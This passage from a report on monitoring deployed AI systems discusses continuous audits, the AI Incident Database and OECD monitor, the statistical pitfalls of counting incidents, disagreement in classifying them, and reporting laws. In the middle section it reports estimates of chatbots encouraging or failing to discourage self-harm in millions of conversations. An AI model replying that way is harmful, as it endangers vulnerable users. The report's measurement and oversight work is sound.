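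Information often fails to reach the people who need it. A developer may not know how its customers use a model, and a customer may not know what a supplier's application does with its data. Activity logs would help, but they can contain personal data that a company may not legally share. Attendees were also unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

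Companies have little incentive to publicise their failures. Attendees said suppliers will not build monitoring features unless customers are willing to pay for them. Procedures meant to protect people can also discourage monitoring. One attendee described waiting months for permission to run user studies that were exempt from full ethical review.

Cost came up repeatedly, especially for agents that work on long tasks and for systems that need human reviewers. Organisations also struggle to hire people who understand AI well enough to decide what to monitor. One attendee warned that without such people, an organisation may have blind spots and be overconfident.

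How often to monitor remained unsettled. Attendees asked whether monitoring should follow a fixed schedule or be triggered by events, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A paper in the review also raised the question of when to stop re-evaluating a model, for example after a more powerful one replaces it. The risk-modelling experts mentioned in the first section could not agree on a schedule either.

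The survey is good evidence that these difficulties exist, since people in different jobs described similar ones. It is much weaker evidence of how common they are, because the organisers chose many of the attendees, the attendees suggested some of the papers, and one person could supply many of the comments. The literature search ended in June 2025, so the findings also predate today's agents.

The survey also does not show whether monitoring reduces harm, because nobody compared organisations that monitor with similar ones that do not. Such a comparison would be difficult. Careful organisations probably monitor more and also build safer systems, which would make monitoring look more effective than it is. But an organisation that looks for incidents will find more of them, and may appear less safe than one that never checks.

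### Continuous audits

CABCA, a method proposed by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, addresses both the missing methods and the question of frequency. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, the institute's description of the method, says that auditors typically examine a system every six to twelve months. If a fault appears at a random time between yearly audits, the next audit will be six months away on average.

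Continuous auditing based conformity assessment (CABCA) has two phases. In the first, the organisation identifies the system's risks, turns them into measurable requirements and sets up software to collect evidence. In the second, the software keeps checking the data, the model and its performance against those requirements. An outside auditor assesses the evidence and reports to an authority, which can issue or revoke a certificate. ETSI published the method as a European technical specification, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems*, in January 2026. Fraunhofer helped write the specification, according to its *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*.

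Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried CABCA as a proof of concept on one system, which answers questions about medical images, and applied the relevant guidelines only in part. A trial like this can show that software can check such requirements automatically. Researchers would need to follow many certified systems in use and compare them with uncertified ones to find out whether continuous certification prevents harm.

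The method also depends on the kind of thresholds that the workshop attendees could not find. Frequent checks again raise the problem of false alarms. If a certificate depended on passing an ordinary 5% test every day, and the daily results were independent, a sound system would have a 79% chance of failing at least once in 30 days. An authority would need an anytime-valid test, or a rule that lets a company keep its certificate after one failed check. A daily accuracy check is also of little use if the true outcomes arrive two months later.

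### How two public databases collect incidents

Some researchers count the harms that become public instead of asking how organisations monitor their systems. One source is the AI Incident Database, which collects alleged harms and near misses involving AI. Volunteers submit mostly news articles, and human editors group them into incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. By mid-November, the numbering on the database's home page had reached 1828.

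A small group of people has a large influence on what enters the database. Of 5,866 submissions, 123 named contributors made 84%. The editors' interests also matter. The database added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 from May to July 2026, an increase of 47%. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), who writes these roundups for the database, explains that reports about Kosovo's election prompted a deliberate search through older local news. Without those 15 entries, the increase would have been 32%. New entries can also describe old events, such as a wrongful arrest from June 2021 that was added in 2026.

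The number of entries is a poor measure of harm because one entry can cover a single victim or thousands. The Waymo taxis that drove into closed freeway work zones in two states in spring 2026 share one incident number. The more than 20,000 alleged victims of a Taiwanese romance scam also share one, while a man in India who lost about $2,000 to a voice-cloning scam has a separate number.

The other large source is a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the system adds articles to an event for four days. Later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a death could be counted once when it happens and again when the family sues.

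In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, of which 9,218 were incidents and 5,312 were hazards. The OECD site displayed a total of about 17,629 in mid-September and about 17,048 around two days later. The site gave no reason for the drop, but merged duplicates or reclassified entries could explain it.

The OECD total also includes events in which nothing went wrong. On 12 September, the monitor logged two hazards for essentially the same news, that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies wanted to slow AI development. Many of these entries would not count as hazards in this report, which uses the word for conditions that can lead to harm, not for speeches about danger.

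### More use, more reporting or more harm

Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, Booth (2026) wrote in TIME magazine. To interpret such a rise, it helps to split the count into three factors:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in one year, and a database records 100 incidents. The next year there are 30 million conversations and 200 incidents. The number of recorded incidents has doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from 10 to 6.7 per million conversations, because use has tripled. Twice as many recorded incidents may still mean twice as many people hurt, which matters to a health service even if each conversation has become safer.

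This calculation assumes that the database records the same share of harms in both years. If that share changed, the same recorded counts could reflect a different trend. If the database recorded one in ten harms in the first year but only one in 20 in the second, because editors had tired of such stories, the true number of harms rose from 1,000 to 4,000 and the true rate rose by a third, from 100 to 133 per million. If coverage instead improved from one in 20 to one in ten, there were 2,000 harms in each year and the rate fell by two-thirds.

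According to the OECD site, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This does not show that AI systems have become safer, because the amount of AI news does not measure how much the systems are used. More articles about AI investments, for example, would also lower the share.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to distinguish use from harm in American chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, whether or not an injury followed.

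| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | nearly 10 times |
| OECD cases left after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

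By these estimates, the share of such conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%, while both databases suggested a steep rise in harm. Counting victims instead of entries widened this discrepancy. When a language model estimated the number of harms behind each entry in the AI Incident Database, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two general stories, one of which reported how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

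The estimates in the last two rows rest on strong assumptions. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and Mengesha and colleagues applied this figure to every chatbot and to both years. Their figures for bad replies came from OpenAI's tests on especially challenging conversations, so the totals are probably too high. The trend is more believable than the totals, but Mengesha and colleagues still give only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell. The yearly averages also don't show the change within 2025, when they estimate that about 60% of replies were bad until July and 8% by the end of the year.

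### Harms that nobody records

Before a harm enters an incident database, somebody has to notice it, connect it to AI, record it and tell others, and the report then has to reach the database and be accepted as relevant. If only half of the remaining harms passed each of these six steps, fewer than 2% would be counted. Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking victims to get through most easily. A credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a poorer country might never appear.

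*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, and almost all of those reports are in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases over-represent large companies from the English-speaking world. In that study, OpenAI has more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. But OpenAI also has an enormous number of users and constant press coverage, so its incident count does not show that its products are unusually dangerous.

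Reporting may also be getting worse. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance, public interest in AI brings more reports to the AI Incident Database, but each routine failure becomes less newsworthy. The paper suggests that under-reporting is by far the stronger effect, but does not measure it.

Comparing two databases can give a rough estimate of how many harms both have missed. If one lists 100 harms, the other lists 80, and 40 appear in both, the second contains 40% of the first one's cases. If it contains the same share of all harms, there are 80 / 0.4 = 200 in total. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but these databases draw on much the same news, so their overlap would be too large and the estimate too low.

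### Disagreement over what an incident means

Two people may classify the same report differently. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) calls for regular audits of incident databases, partly because some listed cases may not qualify as AI incidents under every definition.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) measured such disagreement. Two experts independently classified ten cases from the AI Incident Database under five schemes. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 on the severity of the harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act. The experts then resolved their disagreements, and the researchers compared eight language models with the agreed answers. Four of the models did worse than chance on the EU risk level.

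After the researchers rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five schemes. This result is encouraging, but they developed and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents. The comparison also favours the model, because its answers were compared with answers that two people had discussed, while each expert's were compared with another person's first attempt. With only ten incidents, one changed answer can move a score by ten percentage points.

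Changing the classifier can therefore create an apparent trend. If a new model rates the same events as more severe, incidents will seem to become more severe on the day of the switch. The MIT team plans to reclassify its whole database with its new model, and the OECD has been reclassifying cases from before it changed its method in November 2024.

### Reports required by law

Mandatory reporting avoids dependence on journalists, and already does so to some extent for car crashes and medical devices. Reporting duties for AI in general are narrow. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues found no duty to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only a few frontier developers and the most serious events, also without public disclosure. As of May 2026, Mengesha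 and colleagues knew of no other such law in force, though New York's takes effect in 2027.

Better reports of individual cases would still miss harms that are too private or too widespread to report one by one. For conversations about self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from chatbot companies, which can count both the bad replies and the conversations in which they occurred.
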